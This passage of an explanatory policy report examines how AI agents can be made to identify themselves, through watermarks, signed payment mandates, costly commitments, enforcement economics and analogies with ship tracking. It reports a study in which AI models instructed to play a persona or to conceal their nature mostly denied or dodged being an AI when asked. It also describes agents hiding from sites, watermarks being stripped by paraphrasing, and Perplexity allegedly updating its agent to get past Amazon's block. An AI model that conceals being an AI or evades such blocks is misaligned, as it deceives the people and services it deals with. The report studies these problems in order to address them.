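The site can't identify which reviews an AI wrote, but it can estimate fairly precisely what share of the whole collection is AI-written, because errors that would be unfair to an individual reviewer largely cancel out. Reviewers also have less reason to remove the watermark, since nobody will punish them for using AI.

The estimate depends on the 80%, which falls if many people edit their text, and it omits AI text without a watermark. A site could therefore mistake a shift towards unmarked models for a decline in AI use. Bulk measurement also doesn't make any particular agent disclose itself, because an agent that hides faces no consequence. But regulators and platforms can use it to see how much AI content there is and judge whether stricter rules are worth the expense.

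### Models that anyone can run

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run the model on their own computer. The usual watermark is in the software that draws each token, not in the weights. People who host a model themselves control that software, as InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* notes, so they can leave the watermark out.

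The AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover the marking duty. A start-up that offers a travel assistant under its own name in the EU therefore can't avoid the duty by using an open model, and a regulator can fine it. Someone who runs the same model at home for their own emails is much harder to find.

The users who leave for an unmarked model are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose that only 5% of a company's users switch, but they had written half of the text that readers most needed to recognise, such as fake reviews. The watermark would then lose half of its value to readers, falling from €8 per user to €4 in the earlier example. That could still justify spending €1 on the watermark, but probably not an expensive system of audits.

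People can avoid disclosure without giving up the better commercial models. They can write an email with a watermarked model and have an unmarked one reword it, which removes most of the watermark. One free model that paraphrases well is enough to make this cheap for everyone, even if every large company obeys the law.

Researchers have tried to build the watermark into a model's weights, so that the model produces watermarked text whatever software runs it. Phan and colleagues report that this could help a developer recognise copies of its model, but that further training or merging the model with another can weaken the watermark. Detecting it may also require many samples of the model's output, which a platform might have but a hotel that received a single email would not.

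## Disclosing what an agent intends to do

An agent ID or a watermark gives the travel site's operators information about the past, such as who registered the agent or which model wrote its email. They also want to know what the agent will do next, but they can't inspect that. The security blog Unmitigated Risk gives the example of an agent that explores a system to see what it offers. Without working controls on what the agent is authorized to do, nobody can distinguish its exploration from an attacker's.

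An agent that reports its plans truthfully may still be wrong about them, even if no one hijacks it. It may say it will hold one seat but end up holding three because it retried when a page timed out. It may find the flight full and look for a train instead. The customer and the start-up may also want different things, so a true statement of what one wants can mislead the site about what the other wants.

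### What a free statement can convey

Economists call statements "cheap talk" when they cost nothing to make and nobody can check them. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides want roughly the same thing.

Suppose the travel site holds a seat while the customer decides. The customer needs between 0 and 60 minutes, with every length equally likely, and only the agent knows how long. The site wants to hold the seat for exactly that time. The agent wants 6 minutes more, to be safe. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual hold and the one it wants.

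If the site believed exact figures, an agent whose customer needed 18 minutes would ask for 24. The site would learn to subtract 6, agents would add more, and the figures would become meaningless. Letting agents say only "short" or "long" works better. The site takes "short" to mean under 18 minutes and holds the seat for the average, 9. It takes "long" to mean 18 to 60 minutes and holds the seat for 39. An agent whose customer needs 10 minutes wants 16, which is closer to 9 than to 39, so it truthfully says "short". An agent whose customer needs 18 minutes wants 24, which is equally far from 9 and 39, so the dividing line is at 18 minutes.

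In this example, each category must be wider than the one below it by four times the extra time the agent wants. The table shows the most that agents can convey.

| Extra time the agent wants | Categories the site can believe | Dividing lines, in minutes | Typical error in the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 4, 12, 24 and 40 | 4.5 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 4 | 3, 14 and 33 | 6.2 minutes |
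| 6 minutes | 2 | 18 | 10.5 minutes |
| 15 minutes or more | 1 | None | 17.3 minutes |

Both sides do better on average with more categories. But if the site ignores what agents tell it, agents have no reason to choose their words carefully, so useful cheap talk may never start.

A reseller wants the longest hold it can get, so it will always say it needs a long one. If the site can't tell resellers from customers, it will probably shorten the hold for everyone who asks for a long one, including customers who need the time. Free statements work best when an agent gains nothing by lying. For example, an agent that only wants to read fares can ask for a plain-text page, which uses fewer resources on both sides.

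People give some credit to statements that cost nothing to make, even when the speaker has a reason to bluff. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, asked American adults about a country that threatens another with war over territory. In one experiment, 54% of those told that the threat had cost nothing still found it credible.

### Records, limits and commitments

The site can't observe the agent's intention. One substitute is a signed record of what the customer authorised. The record shows what the agent is supposed to do, and it stays the same if the agent gets confused or someone hijacks it.

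An agent's intentions matter less when a technical limit restricts what it can do. A payment token that works for only one purchase protects the customer's card whether the agent is honest, mistaken or hijacked. The limit has to be outside the agent, as ZITADEL's *AI agents don't need to break in* explains. If a user tells an agent only to suggest changes and nothing else enforces this, the agent can still make the changes, and the system will treat them as a valid request from a valid credential. ZITADEL sells identity software, but the point holds for any supplier. Technical limits can't prevent every unwanted action. The travel site can stop an agent from holding two seats, but not from keeping a copy of a fare.

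The start-up can cover some of that gap with a commitment that is costly to break, such as the warranty against copied fares described earlier.

### One purchase with signed authorisation

AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, combines a signed record with technical limits. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. Suppose the customer wants the agent to buy the Lisbon flight while they are at work, for no more than €300. Under the current rules, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

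1. The agent turns the request into two draft "mandates". The checkout mandate lists the flights it may buy and the sites it may buy them from. The payment mandate names the card and sets the €300 limit.
2. An ordinary program with no language model in it shows the drafts to the customer, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The program signs them. The mandates are "open" at this stage, because nobody has chosen a flight yet. They include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as is practical.
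3. The agent finds a flight. The travel site signs a description of exactly what it is selling and at what price, and asks for a mandate.
4. The agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that one purchase and attaches the customer's open ones.
5. The company that holds the customer's card details checks the payment mandates against the limits and issues a token for this purchase.
6. The travel site checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks the payment. Both return signed receipts.

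The rules require ordinary code to do all the checking, in case the agent itself is an attacker. A hijacked agent could not use these mandates to buy a €900 ticket. If the customer later complains about the dates, the mandates and receipts show what the customer approved and what the site sold. AP2 leaves others to decide who should then pay.

The €300 limit is in the payment mandate, which does not go to the travel site, so the site can't simply raise its price to €300. A site that processes its own payments might still see the limit after the sale and use it when setting later prices.

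The record has weaknesses. AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign in place of the customer, in which case the site has only the provider's word that the customer agreed. Vague requests are also hard to put into a form the customer can sign. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. The price is easy to state, but AP2 can limit the goods only through lists of acceptable items and sellers. The agent would have to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of seats, and a customer who signed without reading the list would be approving any misunderstanding in it. A seller that finds the request unclear can ask for the customer to come back and confirm.

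The agent may also have reasons that the mandate does not record. If three flights meet the limits, it can pick the one that earns the start-up a commission. An earlier version of AP2 had an "Intent Mandate", but it also recorded the conditions for a purchase, not anyone's motives.

Other organisations are working on similar records. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, has proposed services that would let the companies involved in a payment look up what a consumer authorised. It also reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, while 37% would let it authorise a payment. Agents may therefore compare many products without reaching the checkout. In the sample purchases in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the seller asks for no mandate before checkout.

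### Four ways to make a promise costly

Quek classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The paper is about threats and promises between countries, but its categories also fit companies.

Sunk costs are paid up front and can't be recovered. For example, the start-up might pay an outside firm to audit how it handles the fares its agents read. It has spent that money whether or not it goes on to sell them.

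Instalment costs are fixed too, but the sender pays them later. The start-up might agree to pay for monthly inspections for three years. Quek points out that a sender may be able to stop paying, so the promise may need backing, such as a large cancellation fee.

With reducible costs, the sender pays in advance and gets some of the money back by doing what it said it would. The travel site could charge an agent €2 to search and take €2 off the ticket if the customer buys. A bond is another example.

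Tied-hands costs arise only if the sender breaks its word. The start-up could sign a contract to pay the site €5,000 if it passes on any fares.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four categories to governments and AI developers. Its examples include registration requirements as a sunk cost, ongoing verification of AI systems as an instalment cost, investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost, and public commitments to test models as tying hands. It warns that people may misread such signals, and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

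Only reducible and tied-hands costs give the start-up a reason to keep its promise after making it. Paying for an audit suggests that the start-up expects to earn the money back, but it could do so by selling fares.

In a December 2017 study of 1,707 American adults, Quek tested how believable each kind of cost makes a threat. Each person read that a country's threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry it out.

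| Kind of cost | Average rating at no cost | At low cost | At high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when the sender could get it back. For the other three kinds, a low cost did no better than none, perhaps because a half-hearted signal suggests that the sender lacks resolve. This favours small refundable charges for agents, but the evidence is weak. Ratings of the four threats in the "no cost" column differ by up to 1.34 points, so the wording mattered more than a high cost did for every kind except reducible costs. Participants were also judging an imaginary war with nothing at stake for themselves, and the experiment did not test whether senders keep their word.

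### Whether agents should state a purpose

In *To build a better Internet in the age of AI*, Romm and Hufnagel propose on behalf of Cloudflare that every AI bot should have one purpose and declare it. They mainly discuss crawlers. A site owner may want to allow a crawler that builds a search index but block one that collects training data. OpenAI makes this possible by running separate bots for the two. Google also used the pages it collected for search in its AI summaries, so owners who wanted to appear in search results had little control over the summaries. Some operators argue that separate crawlers would cost more. Romm and Hufnagel reply that an operator has to process a page for each use anyway, and that a second request costs it almost nothing. They acknowledge that the extra visits cost websites something.

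Cloudflare's controls have since begun to distinguish agents by purpose. Lee and Becker describe separate categories for agents that visit a page for a person, for checkout, and for data collection, which includes price scraping. They also announced that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would by default block agents, but not search crawlers, from pages with advertisements on newly added sites. An agent can therefore be blocked for stating its purpose honestly, and some operators will be tempted to choose a category that is less likely to be blocked.

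Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, think authorised scope is enough. They see an agent as a way for customers to use access they already have, much like a browser. It should identify itself and the person who authorised it, or show only that it has authorisation if that person could have visited anonymously. It does wrong if it goes beyond what the person authorised, for instance by collecting training data for its developer. They treat a rule about purpose as already covered by the duty to stay within that authorisation. But in their introduction they also ask agents to identify their purpose, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

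A third group puts intent above identity. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the web's new identity systems will tell a site who is visiting but not whether to admit them. ZITADEL similarly argues that a credential shows what an agent is permitted to do but not what it intends to do. They are right that a valid ID doesn't settle whether to admit an agent. But the site still needs identity to use any evidence about intent. It can't rely on a signed authorisation without knowing whose signature it is, and nobody can penalise a broken promise without finding whoever made it.

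### Comparing prices for a rival

Suppose an agent has genuine authority to compare prices, but the fares it reads end up with the travel site's main rival. The customer may be an ordinary traveller, and the start-up copies every fare its agents see and sells the list. Or the rival may be the customer, and the agent is comparing prices as instructed.

A signed authorisation wouldn't expose either scheme, even if the site asked for one before checkout, because the traveller and the rival each authorised a comparison.

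Under the scope rule, the start-up did wrong because the traveller never agreed to the sale of the fares, but the site can't see that the sale happened. The rule allows what the rival's agent did, since it stayed within its instructions. Pattison and colleagues count price scraping by competitors among the mostly harmful uses of older bots, but they also doubt that protecting a competitive position is a good reason to block agents. If the rival uses the list to undercut the site, travellers pay less, so it isn't obvious that the law should help the site keep its fares from competitors.

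A statement of purpose is more useful if the site asks the right question. "Comparing prices" is true in both cases, but if the site asks who will receive the fares, the start-up or the rival has to lie, and the site can punish that specific lie if it finds out.

Looking for the agent's own intent would miss the start-up's scheme, because the start-up can copy the fares from its server logs without ever instructing the agent's model to collect them.

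Limits and refundable charges work against the rival but not against the start-up. Suppose the rival wants 50,000 fares a day and the site shows each registered customer's agent no more than 50. The rival would need 1,000 registered identities, and at €2 a search it would lose €2,000 a day because it never buys a ticket. A traveller who searches five such sites and buys from one loses €8. But a start-up with 1,000 travellers a day gets the 50,000 fares from its customers' genuine searches, and those customers pay the charges.

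The remaining option is a commitment by the start-up. If the rival pays €1,000 a month for the list and the site has a one-in-five chance of discovering this each month, the penalty for breaking the commitment has to be more than €5,000. The site could improve its chances by changing some fares by a few cents for each operator and watching for those figures in the rival's advertisements. If the rival never publishes them, only an inspection of the start-up's systems would reveal the copying, and that could easily cost more than the fares are worth. In that case, the site should assume that its rivals can see any fare it shows to an agent.

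## Finding agents that do not disclose

A bond or a signed authorisation binds an agent only if the agent identifies itself. An agent that visits the travel site as though it were a person avoids both, along with any penalty for false claims. To change this, the site or a regulator has to find silent agents and make silence unprofitable.

### When silence pays

The economist Gary Becker gave the basic condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, breaking a rule pays when the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction:

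g > p × s

Here g is what an agent gains by hiding, p is the chance that someone catches it, and s is the sanction.

In the booking example, one site in five refuses a declared agent, so hiding saves the customer a fifth of the €10 gain, or €2 on average. To make hiding unprofitable, the sanction has to exceed €4 if sites catch half of all hidden agents, and €200 if they catch one in a hundred.

Catching a few agents and fining their deployers heavily costs less than catching many, because raising a fine costs almost nothing while catching more agents takes staff and software. But a heavy fine does more harm than a light one if it falls on the wrong party, and many deployers could never pay it.

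Good records reduce the fine needed to deter hiding. Suppose a start-up makes 1,000 bookings through hidden agents, with a 1% chance of detection on each. Its chance of getting caught at least once is 1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or more than 99.9%. If a regulator could then inspect its logs and fine it for all 1,000 bookings, just over €2 per booking would make the hiding unprofitable. Occasional hiding is harder to deter. A start-up that hid on only ten bookings would have about a 10% chance of getting caught, so the fine would have to be about €21 per booking.

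### Deployers with no money or no address

A site can refuse a hidden agent as soon as it recognises one, but nobody can fine the deployer without identifying them. If sites recognise half of hidden agents and trace a tenth of those to their deployers, the chance of a fine is 5%, and the fine has to exceed €40.

Some deployers, like the fraudster in the earlier example, have only €30 that anyone can seize. To deter such a deployer from hiding on a single booking, the chance of a fine has to exceed 6.7%. Over 1,000 bookings, the deployer could gain €2,000 by hiding and still lose only €30, so the fine is hardly a deterrent. Sites have to stop the deployer's agent while it is working, by cancelling its bookings or refusing new ones.

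### Lighter sanctions for deployers that report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that leniency can make enforcement cheaper without weakening deterrence if people who report themselves pay slightly less than the average sanction they would face by waiting.

Suppose the fine for hiding is €300 and the chance of detection is 1%. A deployer that stays silent pays €3 on average, so it does better to report itself if it can do so for €2.50. A deployer that hides and then reports still loses money, because €2.50 is more than the €2 it gained by hiding. Investigators can then spend their time on the deployers that haven't come forward.

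The reduced fine for deployers who report themselves has to stay between €2 and €3. At €1, deployers would hide, report themselves and keep the other €1 they saved by hiding. At €3.50, they would stay hidden and risk being caught. The offer also has to end once an investigator contacts a deployer, or deployers will wait to be contacted before they confess.

With these figures, a deployer would expect to lose money by hiding deliberately, so many of the reports would probably concern accidents. For example, a software update might strip the signature from a start-up's requests for a week. If the penalty for admitting the fault were as large as the penalty for getting caught, the start-up would have a reason to fix it quietly. A deployer that nobody can trace expects to pay nothing, so no discount will persuade it to come forward.

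### What detection errors do to people

Suppose 100 undeclared agents and 900 people visit the travel site. A detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 5% of the people will flag 90 agents and 45 people. It classifies 94.5% of the 1,000 visitors correctly, but a third of those it flags are people.

| Undeclared agents among 1,000 visitors | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
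|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

As with watermarks, flags become less reliable when there are fewer undisclosed agents to find, so a site that has persuaded most agents to disclose should be more cautious about acting on a flag.

If the site turns away everyone it flags, it loses 45 human customers to keep out 90 agents. This is worthwhile only if a hidden agent costs the site at least half as much as a human customer brings in. A reseller's agent that holds forty seats may cost that much. An agent that buys one ticket for an ordinary traveller brings in money, so the site loses more by turning it away.

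With a milder response, such as asking flagged visitors to confirm the booking on their phones, the 45 people would lose a few seconds instead of a flight. The site could also run a second test. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, 81 agents and about two people would remain flagged. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since both tests may flag someone who browses in an unusual way.

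A flag alone is too weak to justify a fine. The site would need other evidence, such as the deployer's records. A watermark might help with emails, but detectors miss most short messages.

### How often agents identify themselves

Agents' own declarations can't show how many agents don't disclose. Most of the evidence about agents comes from what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues, for example, found that 21 of 30 products had no documented default disclosure, but agents in use may identify themselves more or less often than the documentation suggests.

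Crawlers are easier to study because a website can state its rules for automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, then check its logs to see whether a crawler that gives its name follows them. Compliance is voluntary. Pattison and colleagues say that most scrapers still respect the file, but that some early AI agents, including Perplexity's PerplexityBot, ignored it.

Kim and colleagues tested compliance directly in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) by changing the rules on one institution's websites and watching 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. Both accounts can be right if most crawlers obey when they lose little by doing so, as Becker's condition would predict. The figures for named bots may also overstate compliance among crawlers in general, because the operator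 of a bot that gives its name can expect blame if it breaks the rules.

### Asking an agent whether it is an AI

The hotel clerk who receives an agent's email can use a simpler method and ask whether the sender is an AI. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would answer this question honestly. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They note that the EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act require AI systems to identify themselves but give little guidance on what this means in a live conversation.

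The study asked six models whether they were human, using 20 wordings such as "Are you a human?" Each model answered every wording ten times under each of 35 sets of instructions, for 7,000 tests per model. A reply counted as disclosure only if it clearly stated that the model was an AI, so jokes and evasive replies counted as failures.

| Instructions given to the model | How often it said it was an AI |
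|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always for most models, much less for Hume's EVI |
| Play a person with a name and an age | Under 50% for most models |
| Play that person and stay in character | Lower still |
| Conceal being an AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

The role-play result matters most for ordinary businesses. A start-up that gives its travel assistant a woman's name and a cheerful manner could unintentionally stop it from answering honestly when asked if it is an AI. Longer descriptions of the character could suppress disclosure further. Gausen and colleagues also instructed the model to always disclose when asked, but when other instructions told it to conceal what it was, it disclosed less than 25% of the time.

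These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Each test was a single question in English, while a suspicious clerk might ask more than once. Answers can also depend on the medium, since OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in writing.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether they are an AI, whatever a deployer tells them. Until then, a model could play a character. Developers already use similar training to stop models from producing harmful material, and the high scores under ordinary instructions suggest that it could work here.

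Such training would let the clerk detect an agent with almost no effort, but it would help only people who think to ask. Gausen and colleagues give the example of criminals who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom, where a frightened parent is unlikely to wonder whether the caller is a machine. A deployer who wants to deceive people could also choose a model without the training.

### Amazon and Perplexity

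The best-known legal dispute over an undeclared agent concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in assistant can shop for the user. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says in its complaint that it told Perplexity that agents must act openly in its store and that Comet had no permission to operate there. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and it alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it.

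Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon sued Perplexity in November, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet assistant was shopping on a person's behalf. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order that month and overturned it on 4 August.

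Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. Federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission. Comet runs on the customer's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

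This was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on agents and the anti-hacking law, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and set no general rule about agents. A court might rule differently on an agent that visits Amazon from its developer's own servers.

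The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case returned to the district court. In the latest reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

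The appeals court did not decide whether an agent has to declare itself, but its ruling removes one possible sanction for not doing so, at least for agents that run on a customer's machine. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, and because its customers have agreed to those terms, the easiest sanction may be one on the shopper, such as closing an account. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access. A customer could lose years of purchases and messages this way because the agent's developer decided that it would not identify itself.

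### Agents in a customer's own session

Many agents, including Comet's assistant, work in the customer's own browser or app after the customer has signed in. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that a service may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may sometimes detect automation, but it can't reliably establish that the customer authorised what the agent is doing. The briefing advises organisations not to rely on detection.

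However, the site does know whose account it is, so it can apply the same rules to the account holder whether a person or an agent is clicking. Loosemore suggests safeguards on the actions themselves, such as a spending cap, confirmation from the customer before anything unusual, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. The travel site could let any signed-in account hold up to two seats and ask the customer to confirm any charge over €500. Those rules would stop a hijacked agent from spending thousands, even if the site never learned that an agent was there.

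Under these limits, customers who don't use an agent also have to confirm large purchases. But everyone gets the same request, so nobody has to prove that they are human. The limits don't help where it matters whether the writer is human, as on a support forum whose members want to talk to other people.

### Sites that refuse agents for declaring themselves

In Chen and colleagues' tests, about one in five sites refused agents that declared themselves. If such a site also fails to detect some of the agents that hide, hiding is the only way for an agent to get in.

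In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails that appeared to come from AI agents (Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). The sender of the first had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and had been told never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. According to the email, it said it was an AI in the first line of everything it posted, and sites refused it just as they would a scraper that didn't identify itself. The second email described a survey of 257 forums on a network called Lemmy that required an application to join. Eight had added instructions to the form to catch AI applicants. Such traps catch agents that follow instructions carelessly, including honest ones.

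Schneier accepted that a person might have been posing as an agent, so the emails are weak evidence of how agents behave. But the incentive they describe is real, and Amazon's dispute with Meta shows it on a larger scale. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store. Constantin reports that one of Amazon's objections was that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon also wants the right to refuse agents that do identify themselves. It had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta declined.

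TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. OpenAI already signs ChatGPT Agent's requests, but if Amazon blocks agents whether or not they sign, developers will have no reason to sign requests to its store.

Refusals also raise the sanction needed to deter hiding. The table uses the booking worth €10 and assumes that a hidden agent is never refused.

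| Sites that refuse declared agents | Gain from hiding | Sanction must exceed, if sites catch half | Sanction must exceed, if sites catch one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in twenty | €0.50 | €1 | €50 |
| One in five | €2 | €4 | €200 |
| One in two | €5 | €10 | €500 |

Cutting the share of sites that refuse disclosed agents from one in five to one in twenty lowers the sanction needed to deter hiding as much as catching four times as many hidden agents would, and it doesn't lead to more false accusations against people.

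Sites have reasons to refuse agents. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person, and agents may never load the advertisements that fund a page. A site with this problem could instead slow declared agents down or charge them a small fee. Agents would still declare themselves as long as they did better by declaring than by hiding.

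### Publishing how sites treat agents

Sites often block agents or give them worse service without telling anyone. Pattison and colleagues propose requiring platforms to disclose what access they give agents, what they block and why. In return, agents would identify themselves. Customers whose agents keep failing would learn whether the agent or the site was at fault, and could switch to a site that accepts agents.

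If sites published their policies on agents, fewer agents might hide, even if no site changed its policy. Suppose one site in five refuses declared agents but nobody knows which ones. A start-up that wants access to every site may hide its agent at all of them. If every site published its policy, the start-up would have a reason to hide only at the sites that refuse declared agents. It could declare at the rest, where passing for a person would only add to its costs.

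At those sites, publishing a refusal does not weaken the incentive to hide. Pattison and colleagues therefore also want limits on refusals. They would let a site restrict agents if it faced a concrete risk, such as fraud or overloaded servers, and no milder measure would work. They would not let it do so to protect its competitive position, and perhaps not to protect its advertising income. Limiting refusals is much more controversial than publishing them. Constantin reports that Amazon wants businesses to decide for themselves whether to take part, as restaurants do with delivery apps. Amazon has also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Requiring sites to give reasons would show how much a refusal was based on security and how much on sales.

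A site that misstated its policy would be easier to catch than a hidden agent, because testers can send declared and undeclared visits to the same page and compare the results, much as Chen and colleagues did. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use its existing powers against a company that sells subscriptions as full access but quietly blocks subscribers' agents. Pattison and colleagues think this could count as deception if the blocking would affect people's decision to subscribe. They acknowledge that the FTC can't create a general right of access for agents on its own, which would probably take legislation. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a related bill, the AI AGENT Act, on 29 June 2026.

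Publishing a policy should take a site little work, since it has already decided whom to block. Detailed rules could help abusive operators get around them. The site can avoid most of this problem by stating what it allows, such as 50 fares a day for a signed agent, and keeping its detection methods private.

If lawmakers required agents to declare themselves before requiring sites to publish their policies on agents, sites could still refuse agents in secret, and deployers that obeyed would lose bookings to those that didn't. Requiring sites to publish first would let honest deployers see where declaring is safe before they had to do it everywhere.

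## What identification rules for ships, aircraft, drones and phone calls show

Governments already require identification for ships, aircraft, drones and phone calls. Regulators published cost estimates for several of these rules, and researchers and auditors have studied how well the rules work. The four systems show who ended up paying, how people avoided disclosure, and how others used the information.

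### Ships

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio device that continuously broadcasts a ship's identity, type, position, course and speed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, required three groups of ships to carry AIS by the end of 2004, according to its *AIS transponders*. These were ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages, and all passenger ships. Many fishing boats fall outside these limits.

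Shipowners pay for the equipment. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Automatic Identification System Rule* put the cost at $3,200 for a full device or $700 for a less powerful one, plus $250 in recurring costs. It let some fishing and small passenger vessels use the cheaper device.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Vessel Requirements for Notices of Arrival and Departure and Automatic Identification System* (2015) extended AIS requirements to more commercial vessels. It estimated a cost of $46.1 million over ten years, nearly all of it for AIS, shared among about 18,000 owners and operators. It valued preventing injuries and deaths through AIS at only $25.1 million at the same discount rate. That figure excludes security benefits, which are harder to price, and Congress had already required most of the extension. Where the Coast Guard had a choice, it left out smaller vessels without dangerous cargo, because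 the benefits didn't justify the cost.

A ship that broadcasts its position over AIS is less likely to be hit, so its owner has a reason to use AIS even without a law. The Coast Guard could also check the broadcasts against the notice each ship sends before arrival, which states where it intends to go, and against radar, which shows where the ship is even when it isn't broadcasting. A ship that gives a false destination or switches off its AIS leaves a discrepancy that someone can investigate.

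Satellites extend this check to the open sea. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) compared radar images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions. The images covered more than 15% of the ocean, including the coastal waters where most industrial activity takes place. Public tracking data missed 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21% to 30% of other vessel activity.

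These figures do not measure lawbreaking. Paolo and colleagues note that AIS rules vary by country, vessel size and activity, so many of the missing vessels may have had no duty to broadcast. Others may have broadcast where satellites receive AIS signals poorly.

In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) studied vessels that had AIS and apparently switched it off. They looked for gaps in transmission of at least 12 hours, more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in places with good satellite reception. Between 2017 and 2019 they found 55,368 suspected cases, which hid between 3% and 6% of fishing vessels' time in those waters. In tests against known cases, about one in seven of the gaps the method flagged was not deliberate.

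The two studies cover different waters, so their results can't be added together. But they suggest that vessels that never broadcast leave a much larger gap in the public record than vessels that broadcast and then stop. Stricter enforcement would do little about the vessels that never broadcast if the law doesn't cover them.

The marine insurers' association IUMI explains in *Regulatory framework for AIS going dark and switching off* that a ship's master may legally switch AIS off if leaving it on would endanger the ship, for example near pirates. Welch and colleagues found that tuna vessels often went silent in such waters. They also found many gaps off Alaska, where American trawlers were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. The US authorities could still follow those trawlers through a separate tracking system that rivals can't read. The gaps off Argentina were more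 suspicious. One vessel, the *Oyang 77*, switched off its AIS nine times near the edge of Argentine waters before the coast guard caught it and charged it with illegal fishing.

War has made it harder to tell why a ship has stopped identifying itself. *Going dark*, by the law firm HFW, describes how many innocent ships near the Strait of Hormuz went silent for safety in 2026, which made them look like ships evading sanctions.

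Some ships broadcast false information instead. AIS messages carry no cryptographic signature, so a ship can send another ship's details. S&P Global (2025) found a signal near a known oil-transfer hub that used the name and identification numbers of the *Valentine*, a tanker scrapped in India seven years earlier. In December 2025 the US Coast Guard boarded the tanker *Skipper*, which had broadcast false positions and, according to US officials, falsely claimed to be registered in Guyana (SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity*).

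False ship registration is common. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) recorded 529 ships falsely flying a country's flag in the year to April 2026, according to Global Trade Magazine. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* quotes the IMO as saying that no binding international framework governs ship registration. The IMO approved voluntary guidelines in April. An agent ID would have the same weakness if any company could set up a registry and nobody checked its entries.

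### Aircraft

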